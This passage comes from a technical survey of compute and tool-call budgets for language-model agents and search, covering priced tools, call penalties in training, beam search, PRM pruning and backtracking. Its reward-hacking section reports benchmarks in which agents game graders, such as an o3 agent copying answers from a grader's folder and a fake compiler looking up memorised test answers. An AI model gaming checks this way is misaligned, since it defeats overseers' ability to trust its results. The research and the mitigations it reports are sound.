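The tool-call budget in BATS also limits how many candidates reach the judge, since a larger budget allows more attempts. Raising it therefore carries some of the same risk as raising N in best-of-N. A wrong answer can pass the check, for instance if the agent has misread a page, and each further attempt is another opportunity for the judge to select such an answer over a correct one. Liu and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Accuracy was still improving at the budgets they tested, so any such errors had not yet outweighed the benefit of extra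 attempts.

### Calls with different prices

A cap on the number of calls works well if they all cost about the same. For tools with different prices, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, give the agent a monetary budget for each task. They added invented prices to 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark in which agents combine several online services. Each task had 20 tools priced at 5 to 50 units per call and a total budget of 50 units. A run that went over budget earned nothing, however good its answer.

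| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | GPT-5 nano: within budget | GPT-5 nano: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No price information | 34.5% | 19.1% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 67.2% | 30.9% | 87.6% | 48.5% |
| Fixed quota per tool | 100% | 46.4% | 100% | 57.7% |
| BATS | 100% | 53.0% | 100% | 52.8% |
| INTENT | 100% | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% |

Putting the prices in the prompt sets a soft cap, which the agents exceeded on 32.8% of tasks with GPT-4.1 mini and 12.4% with GPT-5 nano, often by repeating calls that had failed. The last three methods block any call that would exceed the budget.

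Blocking calls did not seem to make the agents worse at solving tasks. Under the soft cap, GPT-4.1 mini solved 46% of the tasks on which it stayed within budget. With fixed quotas, it stayed within budget on every task and solved 46.4%. The runs that would otherwise have gone over budget thus appear to have succeeded about as often as the rest.

INTENT, the method that Liu, Tian and colleagues propose, can block a call that the agent could afford if the rest of its plan would cost too much. When the agent proposes a call, the system simulates the remaining plan on the assumption that every call succeeds. A trained predictor then estimates the probability ρ that each call will return what the agent needs. An agent that repeats a call until it works needs 1/ρ tries on average, so a call with price P has an expected cost of P/ρ. The system allows the proposed call if the agent can afford it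 and

γ · Σₖ Pₖ/ρₖ ≤ remaining budget

The sum covers all the calls in the simulated plan, and γ controls how cautious the system is. If the forecast is too high, the system blocks the call and shows the forecast to the agent, which can then make a cheaper plan.

Suppose the plan contains a call priced at 10 with a 50% chance of success and one priced at 15 with a 75% chance. Their prices add up to 25, but each has an expected cost of 20, for a total of 40. With 35 units left and γ = 1, the system blocks the plan. With γ = 0.8, the forecast drops to 32 and the system allows it. The formula assumes that the agent learns nothing from a failed call, so it overstates the cost when a second attempt is more likely to succeed than the first.

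INTENT solved the most tasks with both models. With GPT-4.1 mini, it used 1.7 times as many tokens as the agent without price information, and with GPT-5 nano, 2.4 times as many. BATS used 4.1 and 5.8 times as many. BATS may have been at a disadvantage, because its advice about queries and pages suits web research better than a market of 20 differently priced tools. The prices were also random, so an expensive tool was no more likely to be good than a cheap one. In a real market, choosing the cheaper tool could reduce accuracy more than it did here.

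*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adapt when the price of a tool call changes. Each model had $10,000 to spend on web searches while it described 500 people, places and other subjects that users had mentioned in real chat logs. The researchers varied the price of a search up to $10,000, at which a model could afford only one.

Most models searched less as the price rose, but not by enough to stay within the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest, while Gemma3-27B often overspent even at prices above $50. The prompt in these tests included the number of searches the model could still afford. When the prompt included only the price, the total budget and the number of searches so far, every model failed to limit its spending. Showing the number of calls left, as Budget Tracker does, therefore helps, but the system still needs to refuse calls once the money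 runs out.

A hard limit on the total number of calls across many questions also means deciding which questions should get them. If an agent is limited to 100 searches and can search whenever it chooses, the first 100 questions on which it searches use them all. Wu and colleagues compared the models' choices with a ranking of questions by how much a call actually helped and found little agreement, especially when the limit allowed many calls.

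### Calls that do not help

To measure the benefit of a call, Wu and colleagues ran each model on every question without the tool and again with a required call. They defined the tool's utility on a question as the score with the tool minus the score without it, which can be negative.

Without a search, 350 of GPT-OSS-120B's 500 descriptions scored low or moderate for factual accuracy, and searching improved 44% of these. The other 150 already scored highly, and searching made 32% of them worse. For example, when asked what it knew about "Sky Blue", the model correctly described the colour. After a search, it wrote about Coventry City, an English football club with that nickname, and its score fell from 1 to 0.58. Some of the decline among high scorers may be due to chance, because answers selected for a high but noisy first score tend to score lower the second time. The scores also came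 from a language model, and the human check of its verdicts was limited.

On average, searching still raised this model's score, from 0.61 without searches to 0.76 when it had to search every time. When it could choose, it searched for only 30% of the subjects and scored 0.72, so it missed many useful searches. Being required to search lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy on a set of 314 short factual questions. It answered 65% correctly without searching, 57% when it had to search and 66% when it could choose. A tighter cap on searches might therefore help one model and harm the other.

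Wu and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether it could answer a question unaided, and gave the limited calls to the questions with the greatest predicted need. When the model could search for 40% of the subjects, this raised Gemma3-27B's score from 0.67 to 0.71. But on hard arithmetic problems with a calculator, the same method lowered a Mistral model's accuracy from 51% to 43%. That model used the calculator badly, scoring 52% without it and 28% when it had to use it, so giving it more calls did harm even on problems it could not solve alone.

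Ranking questions by need also requires having all the questions in advance. A service that answers them as they arrive would need a fixed threshold instead, with a hard cap in case too many questions exceed it.

### Penalties and turn caps in training

Developers can also train an agent to make fewer calls. A simple way is to subtract a penalty λ for each call:

reward = judge score − λ · number of calls

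Liu, Tian and colleagues argue that training is a poor way to handle changing prices, because an agent learns the prices and reliability of the tools it trained with and would need frequent retraining as these change. Collecting the training data also means paying for calls. They did not test this argument by training such an agent. INTENT needs some training too, although its predictors worked well after training on only a few thousand records of past calls.

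Even with stable prices, a penalty can teach the generator to skip checks it needs. In the painkiller example, suppose that looking up the two drugs in a database of interactions raises the probability of a correct answer by Δ. If the judge is a reliable answer key that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the lookup increases the expected reward only when Δ is greater than λ. With λ = 0.02, a lookup that prevents an error 1% of the time lowers the expected reward, even if that error could seriously harm the user.

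A fallible judge makes the check look less valuable than it is. If the judge accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability w, the check raises the expected judge score by only

Δ · (a − w)

Suppose a lookup raises accuracy from 70% to 85%, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. Accuracy rises by 15 percentage points, but the judge's acceptance rate rises by only 4.5, so a penalty of 0.05 per call makes skipping the lookup the better strategy. If the judge cannot distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, any penalty makes skipping the lookup better.

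GRPO can discourage a check even when its benefit is far greater than the penalty. Suppose four of the eight candidates in a group make a tool call to check their answer, which raises accuracy from 95% to 99% and carries a penalty of 0.001. The benefit is then 40 times the penalty. In about 78% of groups, all eight answers are correct, so the scores differ only by the penalty. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives each candidate that skipped the check an advantage of +1 and each one that made it −1. Groups with a wrong answer usually favour the check, but they are too rare to compensate. Across all groups, candidates that skip the check have an average advantage of about +0.7.

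Not dividing by the standard deviation would correct this example, because skipping the check would then have an average advantage of about −0.02. A developer could also exempt required checks from the penalty, or penalise only calls that repeat an earlier one. Rewarding the check directly is riskier, since the generator could learn to make the call and ignore the result. Comparing accuracy with and without the tool, as Wu and colleagues do, would help identify prompts that don't need a call, though one pair of runs per prompt gives only a rough indication.

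A turn cap stops a candidate after a fixed number of turns, and a candidate without an answer by then normally scores zero. Among candidates that finish, the number of turns used does not affect the update, so training does not discourage a check that fits within the cap. If the task needs more turns than the cap allows, however, training can reward only candidates that left something out. Lowering the cap in stages, as ThinkPrune does with tokens, would keep some candidates scoring above zero, but it would not ensure that they dropped only unnecessary steps.

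### Tool use and reward hacking

Agents with access to files and a command line can exploit the judging in ways that a text-only generator cannot, such as finding an answer file, changing a test or forging the output of an earlier step. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks in data processing, log analysis, file reconstruction and program optimisation. Each run had a time limit of 15 minutes but no stated limit on tool calls. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

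Exploits were more common in longer tasks, but this does not show that the additional calls caused them. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, the exploit rate rose sharply at a length of five. The fifth step is also the first that the grader checks against information the agent does not have, so the agent can no longer confirm that its work is right. That change, rather than the length, may have caused the jump.

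Harder versions of the tasks also led to more exploits. The median number of calls in successful honest solutions rose from 12 to 23, while the share of runs that exploited the grading rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The harder versions had more data, misleading files, and tighter limits on time and memory, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. The stated sample sizes also seem too small to produce some of the reported rates, such as 0.4% for one model on one task family, which makes small differences unreliable. The broad pattern is more convincing, since no model had a lower exploit rate on the harder versions.

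Thaman argues that exploits become attractive when they take much less work than an honest solution. In one task, the agent had to find certain records in a large log file, which took about eight calls. An o3 agent noticed a folder of data meant for the grader and copied the answers from it in two calls.

This example suggests that a tight cap could make reward hacking worse. With a limit of five calls, the exploit would still fit but the honest solution would not, so only exploiting candidates would earn a reward in training. Thaman did not vary the number of calls allowed, so this is a prediction, but it gives developers a reason to set the cap well above the number of calls that honest solutions need.

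*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) provides some support for the idea that blocking honest solutions encourages exploits. The researchers let three commercial coding agents read and edit the tests for 154 difficult programming problems. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, the agents wrote the expected test answers into their programs in at most 2.1% of cases, so access to the tests alone was not enough to make exploits common. On the other nine, where the tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, each agent did so on two to four problems. Nine problems is a very small sample, and this study did not test a cap on calls either.

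*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 30 tasks involving much larger programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Visible tests check features separately, while hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the written specification requires. The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. The 90th percentile of this gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of a reference program. Program size explained only a modest part of the variation (R² = 0.21).

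Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, a definition that covers more than exploiting loopholes. An agent that builds each feature without cheating but fails to connect them properly also has a gap, and weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones. Some cases were clear exploits, including a supposed 2,900-line compiler that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests. The relationship between the gap and program size therefore reflects both deliberate shortcuts and ordinary mistakes, since larger programs offer more opportunities for each.

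The researchers also tracked the gap as the agents made repeated rounds of revisions. The gap persisted with more rounds, and its 90th percentile often grew. This comes closer to testing a limit on the amount of work, but they did not limit tool calls within a round, and one round can contain many. Keeping the program with the best visible score produced the largest gap for one agent, but for a second agent it produced a smaller gap than another method did, so the effect of this kind of selection is also unclear.

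A developer could set a separate budget for each tool and cap runs of the visible tests more tightly than other calls, because every test run gives the agent more information about the judge, while reading the specification does not. The agent would have fewer chances to fit its program to the tests, but also fewer chances to find ordinary bugs. None of these three benchmarks measures which effect would be larger.

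There is better evidence for restricting what the calls can reach. In a separate comparison, Thaman removed the grader's files from the agent's workspace, protected the grading code, checked each step explicitly and randomised some intermediate results. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Limiting file access alone reduced exploits by 37%, and protecting the grading process alone reduced them by 42%. These measures block known kinds of exploit, so a more capable agent may still find others.

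## Limits on search width and depth

In a search over reasoning steps, the judge's scores for partial solutions determine which ones the generator continues. Operators can limit how many partial solutions the system generates at each step, how many it keeps, and how many steps it takes. The experiments below all test selection at inference, mostly on mathematics problems.

### How beam search works

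The generator writes N possible first steps, a process reward model (PRM) scores them, and the system keeps the w with the highest scores, where w is the beam width. The generator then writes N/w continuations of each one, which brings the total back to N; N/w is called the branching factor. The cycle repeats until the solutions are finished or reach a maximum depth, and the judge then picks one to return.

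| Beam width (w) | Branching factor (N/w) | Dropped at each step | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0 | Best-of-16 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | Beam search |
| 1 | 16 | 15 | Greedy search |

With a branching factor of 1, each partial solution gets one continuation and the system keeps them all until the end, which is best-of-N. With a width of 1, only the top-scoring continuation survives each step, which is greedy search. All three settings in the table generate 16 continuations per step, so at a fixed N the width hardly changes the compute used for generation. A narrower beam does make the system rely more on the judge's early scores, so a low cap on beam width is not cautious in the way that a low cap on N is in best-of-N.

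The benefit of pruning is easiest to see with a perfect judge. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, the generator gets each step right 80% of the time, and it cannot repair a wrong step. A single sample then succeeds 1.2% of the time, and best-of-16 succeeds 17% of the time. Greedy search with 16 continuations per step almost always succeeds, because at each step at least one of the 16 is almost always correct and the judge picks it.

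### Losing every viable partial solution

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses search with an imperfect judge. It calls a partial solution viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer. The search fails at the step where it drops its last viable partial solution.

In their model, the judge's score is the true value of the partial solution plus a fixed bias and a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Let Γ be the largest lead, in true value plus bias, that any viable partial solution has over any dead end, and let γ = Γ/σ be the normalised gap. With V viable partial solutions and D dead ends, greedy search picks a dead end with probability at least

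Φ(a)^V · [1 − Φ(a + γ)^D]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The proof imagines a cutoff score. The first factor is the chance that no viable partial solution has an error above a standard deviations, which keeps them all below the cutoff. The second is the chance that at least one dead end has an error large enough to clear it. The bound holds for any a, so the most informative choice is the one that makes it largest.

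The table shows this for a normalised gap of 1. The last column, computed by numerical integration, gives the exact failure rate when every viable partial solution leads every dead end by the full gap.

| Viable | Dead ends | Lower bound on failure | Exact failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 35% | 61% |
| 1 | 15 | 49% | 74% |
| 2 | 14 | 30% | 56% |

Adding eight partial solutions to the first set makes failure more likely if all eight are dead ends, but less likely if one of them is viable, so that the set has two viable ones. The bound is loose, and comparing lower bounds would not prove which set is safer, but the exact rates put the sets in the same order.

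Joo and Klabjan conclude that a larger N may not solve the problem, since it adds dead ends as well as viable continuations. Their assumptions support this only in part. Suppose each continuation has a one-in-eight chance of being viable, and the leads are again all equal. Doubling N from 8 to 16 then lowers the failure rate of greedy search from about 68% to 60%. Both figures include cases in which the generator produces nothing viable. In this example, viable partial solutions score higher on average than dead ends, and the errors have the same spread in both groups. Best-of-N also improves steadily under these conditions. Adding continuations does harm when the share of viable ones falls, as it may when the system extends weaker partial solutions, or when scores vary more among dead ends than among viable partial solutions.

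Keeping more partial solutions from the same set improves the search more reliably. A search of width w fails only if at least w dead ends outscore every viable partial solution. For the set with one viable partial solution and seven dead ends, raising the width from 1 to 2 cuts the exact failure rate from 61% to 41%.

The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent, which is doubtful because a judge that overrates one version of a wrong idea will probably overrate its near-copies too. Keeping a second candidate in the beam then gives less protection than calculated. The definition of viability also fits current models poorly. A model can write that its last step was wrong and start again, so almost any partial solution is literally viable. If a generator often corrects itself, picking a dead end sets it back but doesn't necessarily make it fail.

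### How errors add up over depth

Beam search never returns to a partial solution it has dropped, so the risks at successive steps compound. If the judge's errors make the search drop its last viable partial solution with probability 2% at each step, about a third of searches will fail within 20 steps, since the probability of avoiding such an error throughout is 0.98^20, or 67%.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the generator. In the 20-step example, greedy search succeeds 67% of the time, compared with 17% for best-of-16, and it stays ahead until the loss reaches about 8.5% per step. But if a better generator gets each step right 95% of the time, best-of-16 with a perfect judge succeeds 99.9% of the time, and a search that loses 2% per step does much worse. The loss would probably shrink with the better generator, since there would be fewer dead ends to overrate, but it would have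 to fall to about 0.004% per step for the search to match best-of-16. Assuming a perfect final judge overstates best-of-N's success rate, so the generator would have to improve more than this calculation implies before best-of-N overtook the search. An operator who upgrades the generator and keeps the old PRM should still test again whether the search helps.

A cap on depth reduces the number of risky decisions, but it also cuts off any solution that needs more steps, as an abrupt token limit does. Pruning less often reduces the number of decisions without cutting off longer solutions. If the system in the example prunes after every fourth step, it makes five decisions instead of 20, and at a 2% loss per decision the total loss drops from 33% to under 10%. The first generator completes a block of four steps correctly only 41% of the time, but 16 attempts almost always include a correct one.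 However, the system writes four steps of a bad solution before dropping it, and the loss per decision may not stay at 2%.

### When guided search falls behind repeated sampling

Early results for guided search were encouraging. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, found that it helped more on problems of moderate difficulty. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that it also helped at small sample sizes, but that the advantage disappeared as the number of samples grew.

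Researchers compared beam search with repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter generators on GSM8K's school problems and the harder MATH collection. The search scored partial solutions with either a process reward model (PRM), which predicted whether each step was correct, or an outcome value model, which estimated the chance that a partial solution would end in a correct answer. At each step, it generated eight continuations for each partial solution it kept. The sample size was the number of complete solutions each method produced. The researchers measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

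The table shows the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for the DeepSeekMath generator. In the last two rows, the training data for the generator and judge excluded the level used for testing.

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 sample | Value model, 32 samples | PRM, 1 sample | PRM, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
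| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guided search did better than repeated sampling at every level with one sample, but worse at every level with 32. It mostly fell further behind on hard and unfamiliar problems, where a more efficient search would be most useful. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the value model with only 4 samples.

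Comparing the methods at equal sample sizes favours guided search, which generates roughly eight times as much text. Its early advantage therefore partly reflects extra computing, and its later deficit is worse than it looks. Measuring coverage favours repeated sampling, because coverage gives full credit for a correct solution even if nobody has yet picked it out. Coverage is the right measure when a program can check every answer, as with formal proofs. When a user receives a single answer, a fallible judge has to pick the correct one from the 32 samples, and repeated sampling may lose some of its advantage.

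To find the cause, Yu and colleagues finished each partial solution several times and counted it as viable if any attempt reached the right answer. With a width of 8 and 64 continuations per step, they traced 77% to 89% of the value model's failed searches to a pruning step that discarded every viable partial solution. The rest failed because the generator produced no viable continuation. Pruning errors were most common where viable partial solutions were rare.

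They also raised the number of possible first steps to as many as 256. More problems then had a viable first step, but the rate at which the judges kept one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. A beam width of 16 narrowed the gap but didn't close it. This is stronger evidence that N can be too large for the judge than the theoretical bound is, because it doesn't assume anything about how errors are distributed.

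The generators and judges were small, and Yu and colleagues did not test larger judges or more training data. They also suspect that noisy step labels in the PRM's training data contributed to its poor results. The sample size at which search falls behind will therefore differ for current systems.

### Tree search against best-of-8

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured the accuracy of the single answer returned, which avoids the difficulty with coverage. It used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math generator and its accompanying PRM on 23 sets of mathematics problems.

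Besides beam search, the methods tried included greedy best-first search and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, so it can return to an earlier branch, and it stops at the first complete solution. MCTS picks a promising partial solution, adds some continuations, has the generator finish the solution from there, and scores the finished text. It passes that score back up the branch, so later rounds favour partial solutions whose completions scored well.

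| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score at the final step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, width 4, six continuations each | 71.8% |
| Greedy search, six continuations | 71.6% |
| Majority vote among eight solutions | 71.4% |
| Greedy search, 20 continuations | 71.2% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

None of the tree searches beat best-of-8, and they generated considerably more text. Both versions of greedy search were significantly worse than best-of-8, but beam search and MCTS were not. Increasing the number of continuations from 6 to 20 did not help greedy search. A Pandora's box stopping rule, applied to continuations instead of whole candidates, reached 71.4% at most.

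At least one of the generator's eight solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so the generator was not the obstacle. The correlation between the PRM's score and correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on problems unlike those in the PRM's training data. Cinquin and colleagues think the less reliable early scores explain why MCTS, which uses only the scores of finished solutions, ranked highest among the tree searches across the collections.

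This pattern is consistent with an assumption in Joo and Klabjan's proof that the judge's errors do not grow as a solution gets longer. The accumulated risk increases with depth even though individual scores become more reliable. The pattern also suggests sampling freely at first and pruning only in the later steps, although neither study tested that.

Results from one generator paired with one PRM cannot show that tree search never works. Cinquin and colleagues expect other PRMs with similar weaknesses to give the same result, but a PRM that ranked early steps well could give a different one.

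### Trusting the ranking less

A system can also keep N and w fixed and follow the judge's ranking less strictly. Yu and colleagues applied the soft best-of-N rule to partial solutions. They drew the survivors with probabilities proportional to exp(score/T), where a higher temperature T makes the draw more even.

At T = 10, the share of pruning steps that kept a viable partial solution rose by 1.6% on GSM8K, 6.1% on MATH and 11.2% on each set of unfamiliar problems. The value model's scores estimate a probability and should lie roughly between 0 and 1, so the highest-scoring partial solution was at most about 11% more likely to be drawn than the lowest. Choosing almost at random therefore worked better than keeping the top eight, possibly because the top eight often resembled one another and a single error could eliminate every viable approach. Yu and colleagues report the effect on pruning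 steps but not on final answers, which would also depend on how many dead ends the system kept.

They also tried finishing each partial solution once and scoring the result, as MCTS does. Relying entirely on those scores raised the same measure by 1.7% on MATH and by 2.5% to 6.0% on unfamiliar problems. Random selection raised it more on the unfamiliar problems and needed no extra computation, whereas finishing 64 partial solutions at every step needs a lot.

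Joo and Klabjan address the resemblance directly. Their method, maximin search, chooses the set of w partial solutions with the highest value of

sum of judge scores − B · √(sum of similarities)

The second sum covers every ordered pair in the set, including each partial solution paired with itself. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is computed from the PRM's internal representation of the text. B sets the strength of the penalty. If similar partial solutions have similar errors, and B is a correct bound on how large and irregular those errors can be, then the penalty equals the largest total error the set could contain, and the method picks the set with the best worst case.

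Suppose a search must keep two of three partial solutions. A scores 0.90 and B′ scores 0.88, and their similarity is 0.9 because they pursue the same idea. C scores 0.80 and has a similarity of 0.2 to each of the others. Ordinary beam search keeps A and B′. Maximin search with a penalty strength of 0.3 keeps A and C, because they score 1.70 − 0.46 = 1.24 together, while A and B′ score 1.78 − 0.58 = 1.20. If C scored only 0.70, maximin search would also keep A and B′.

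The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems. All three methods could develop at most N solutions in parallel, and both searches used a branching factor of 4.

| Generator | N | Best-of-N | PRM beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

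Maximin search gained 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points over ordinary beam search and 0.4 to 4.4 over best-of-N, with about 0.3% more running time. Joo and Klabjan report an average relative improvement over beam search of 17% to 35%, but this does not match their published results. Averaging the relative gains over the four test collections gives 3% to 28%, depending on the generator and N. Most of that comes from the AIME competition problems, where so few answers were correct that a few more produce a large relative gain. In one setting, for example, a gain of about 100% means eight correct answers instead of four in 90 attempts.

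A further test added independent random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 problems. With a noise standard deviation of 1, beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. This supports the claim that a varied beam is less fragile, though the accuracy of beam search without noise on this subset is reported as 76% in one place and 71% in another.

Accuracy also depended on the penalty strength, ranging from 71% to 78% on the same subset for fixed values from 0.03 to 1. Estimating the strength from how much the judge's step scores varied within each solution gave 79% and required no labelled data.

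### Backtracking

The other way to make pruning less dangerous is to let the system undo a choice. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) does this with VGB, an algorithm that moves both forwards and backwards through the tree of partial solutions. VGB aims to sample each output in proportion to the generator's probability times a weight based on the output's final score. This keeps the outputs varied, whereas beam search keeps only the highest-scoring candidates.

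Small errors in the judge's estimates can build up when the sampler cannot backtrack. Suppose the generator writes strings of the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and the target is a random string without c. The judge correctly rules out c but overrates every partial string ending in a by 10%. A sampler that adds one letter at a time in proportion to the judge's estimates then chooses a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 letters, this adds only about 2.4 extra a's on average, well within the standard deviation of 5. Over 10,000 letters, it adds about 238, nearly five standard deviations, and the distribution of outputs barely overlaps with the target distribution.

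VGB assigns a weight to each possible move. The weight for adding a step is the generator's probability for that step times the judge's value for the result. The weight for going back one step is the judge's value for the current partial solution. Half the time, the algorithm stays where it is, which is a technical condition for the proof. Otherwise, it picks a move with probability proportional to its weight.

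Suppose the current partial solution has a value of 0.2. The generator would add step A with probability 75%, leading to a value of 0.1, or step B with probability 25%, leading to 0.4. The weights are 0.075 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for going back, so when VGB moves, it goes back 53% of the time. If the judge had overrated the current partial solution at 0.6, that would rise to 77%. The overrating would also have made VGB more likely to reach this partial solution, and over a long run the two effects cancel in the finished outputs.

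If the final scores are exact and every intermediate score is within a constant factor of its true value, the distribution of finished outputs can be made as close to the target as desired, whatever their length. If the scores are accurate only on average, the guarantee is weaker and the number of moves needed grows much faster with length.

Writing an output of H steps from start to finish takes H moves, while one run of VGB takes on the order of H². Because a run often ends partway through a solution, getting a finished one takes on the order of H³ moves. For 30 steps, these come to 30, 900 and 27,000 moves, ignoring constants and logarithms. A modification that keeps the algorithm at finished outputs for longer brings the total back to H², and Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that methods of this kind cannot do much better.

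The VGB experiments stopped at the first finished output, a shortcut that can bias the results. When completing balanced brackets with about the same number of generator calls, no setting of two competing methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When writing Python test cases, VGB matched the target distribution of output lengths better than step-by-step sampling did, with an error of 70 compared with 92, and the two methods matched the distribution of object types about equally well. None of the main experiments involved mathematical reasoning, so they do not show whether VGB would outperform best-of-N there.

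VGB corrects only errors in the intermediate scores. If the final judge overrates an answer, the target distribution gives that answer too much probability. In the painkiller example, weighting each answer by the exponential of its judge score gives the same distribution as soft best-of-N did with unlimited candidates, and that distribution still included confident falsehoods. Backtracking would reach it more efficiently on long outputs but would not remove the falsehoods.

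### Choosing the width

The simplest test is to hold N fixed and measure final accuracy at several beam widths, including w = N to show whether pruning helps at all. The operator needs trusted answers for this, as when tuning N. The test should also match methods on the amount of text they generate, because matching them on the number of finished solutions would favour the search.

If narrow beams do worse, the operator can find where the losses occur by completing partial solutions from each pruning step, as Yu and colleagues did. Sixteen completions of each of 64 partial solutions over 20 steps comes to about 20,000 completions per problem, so this may be practical for only a few dozen problems. Pruning later would make sense if the losses are concentrated in the early steps, and a wider beam or fewer pruning steps if they are spread evenly.

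Maximin search takes little enough compute to include in the same comparison, but it needs access to the PRM's internal representation, which may not be available if the judge can be reached only through a provider's interface. Random selection needs only the scores. The case for VGB is strongest where a program can check the finished output exactly and the user wants varied results, such as a set of test cases. For a single answer to a mathematics problem, best-of-N is the baseline, and a search that cannot outperform it with equal compute should have its branching factor capped at 1.

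## Dividing one budget among samples, reasoning, tools and judging

Candidates, reasoning, tool calls and judging all draw on the same money, so a developer with a fixed amount to spend cannot set their limits separately. For best-of-N, or for generating and scoring the candidates in one GRPO step, the cost is roughly

cost = Q · N · (a·T + p·k + J)

Here Q is the number of prompts and N the number of candidates per prompt. On average, a candidate contains T tokens at a price of a each, makes k tool calls at a price of p each, and costs J to judge. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) uses a similar sum for inference, with an extra term for coordination. Training adds the cost of updating the weights. In beam search, T includes the tokens in discarded continuations, and J includes the cost of scoring every step.

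Suppose tokens cost $2 per million, each tool call costs 0.1 cents, and judging a candidate costs 0.4 cents. A candidate that uses 8,000 tokens and ten tool calls then costs 1.6 + 1 + 0.4 = 3 cents, so four candidates for each of 1,000 prompts cost $120.

A cap on one quantity can move spending to another. Removing the tools saves 1 cent per candidate, but the saving disappears if the generator writes 5,000 more tokens trying to infer what it could have looked up. A cap on reasoning saves nothing if the developer spends the difference on more candidates, which also gives the judge more chances to pick one it overrates.

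### Sixteen short candidates or four long ones

Sixteen candidates of 2,000 tokens and four of 8,000 both take 32,000 tokens to generate. The table compares these two options, assuming the judge writes 1,000 tokens about each candidate.

| | 16 candidates of 2,000 tokens | 4 candidates of 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the generator writes | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Candidate tokens the judge reads | 32,000 | 32,000 |
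| Tokens the judge writes | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Total tokens written | 48,000 | 36,000 |
| Tokens written one after another, with everything possible in parallel | 3,000 | 9,000 |

The short candidates require a third more written tokens in total, and the judge must read the prompt 16 times instead of four. The difference in writing depends on how the judge works. If it comments on every step and writes half a token per token it reads, it writes 16,000 tokens in both cases.

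The short candidates finish sooner when the system generates all the candidates at once, because it must still generate the tokens within each candidate one after another. At 50 tokens per second, the short candidates and their verdicts take one minute and the long ones take three. On hardware that can handle only one candidate at a time, the short ones take 16 minutes and the long ones take 12.

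The choice also affects how much the system can exploit the judge. In the painkiller example, if reasoning length did not change the mix of answers, average quality would be 7.3 with four candidates and 6.1 with 16. The 16 short candidates would be the better use of the budget only if longer reasoning were fairly useless or the judge were fairly good.

The largest N a budget allows is the budget divided by the amount used to generate and judge one candidate. *NOVA* (2026) uses this relationship to analyse systems that search for new knowledge. With a budget of 48,000 written tokens and 1,000-token verdicts, cutting each candidate from 2,000 tokens to 1,000 raises N from 16 to 24. With 10,000-token verdicts, the same cut leaves N at 4, because the judge uses most of the tokens.

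Candidates vary in length, and a few very long ones can use much of the budget and waiting time. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) reports that the answer that eventually wins a majority vote first takes the lead, on average, at 31% of the length of the longest attempt. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) proposes stopping all attempts once the first few finish and holding a vote among those. This does better than an ordinary majority vote, although it saves less computation when the attempts run one after another.

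### Many attempts or one long effort at equal compute

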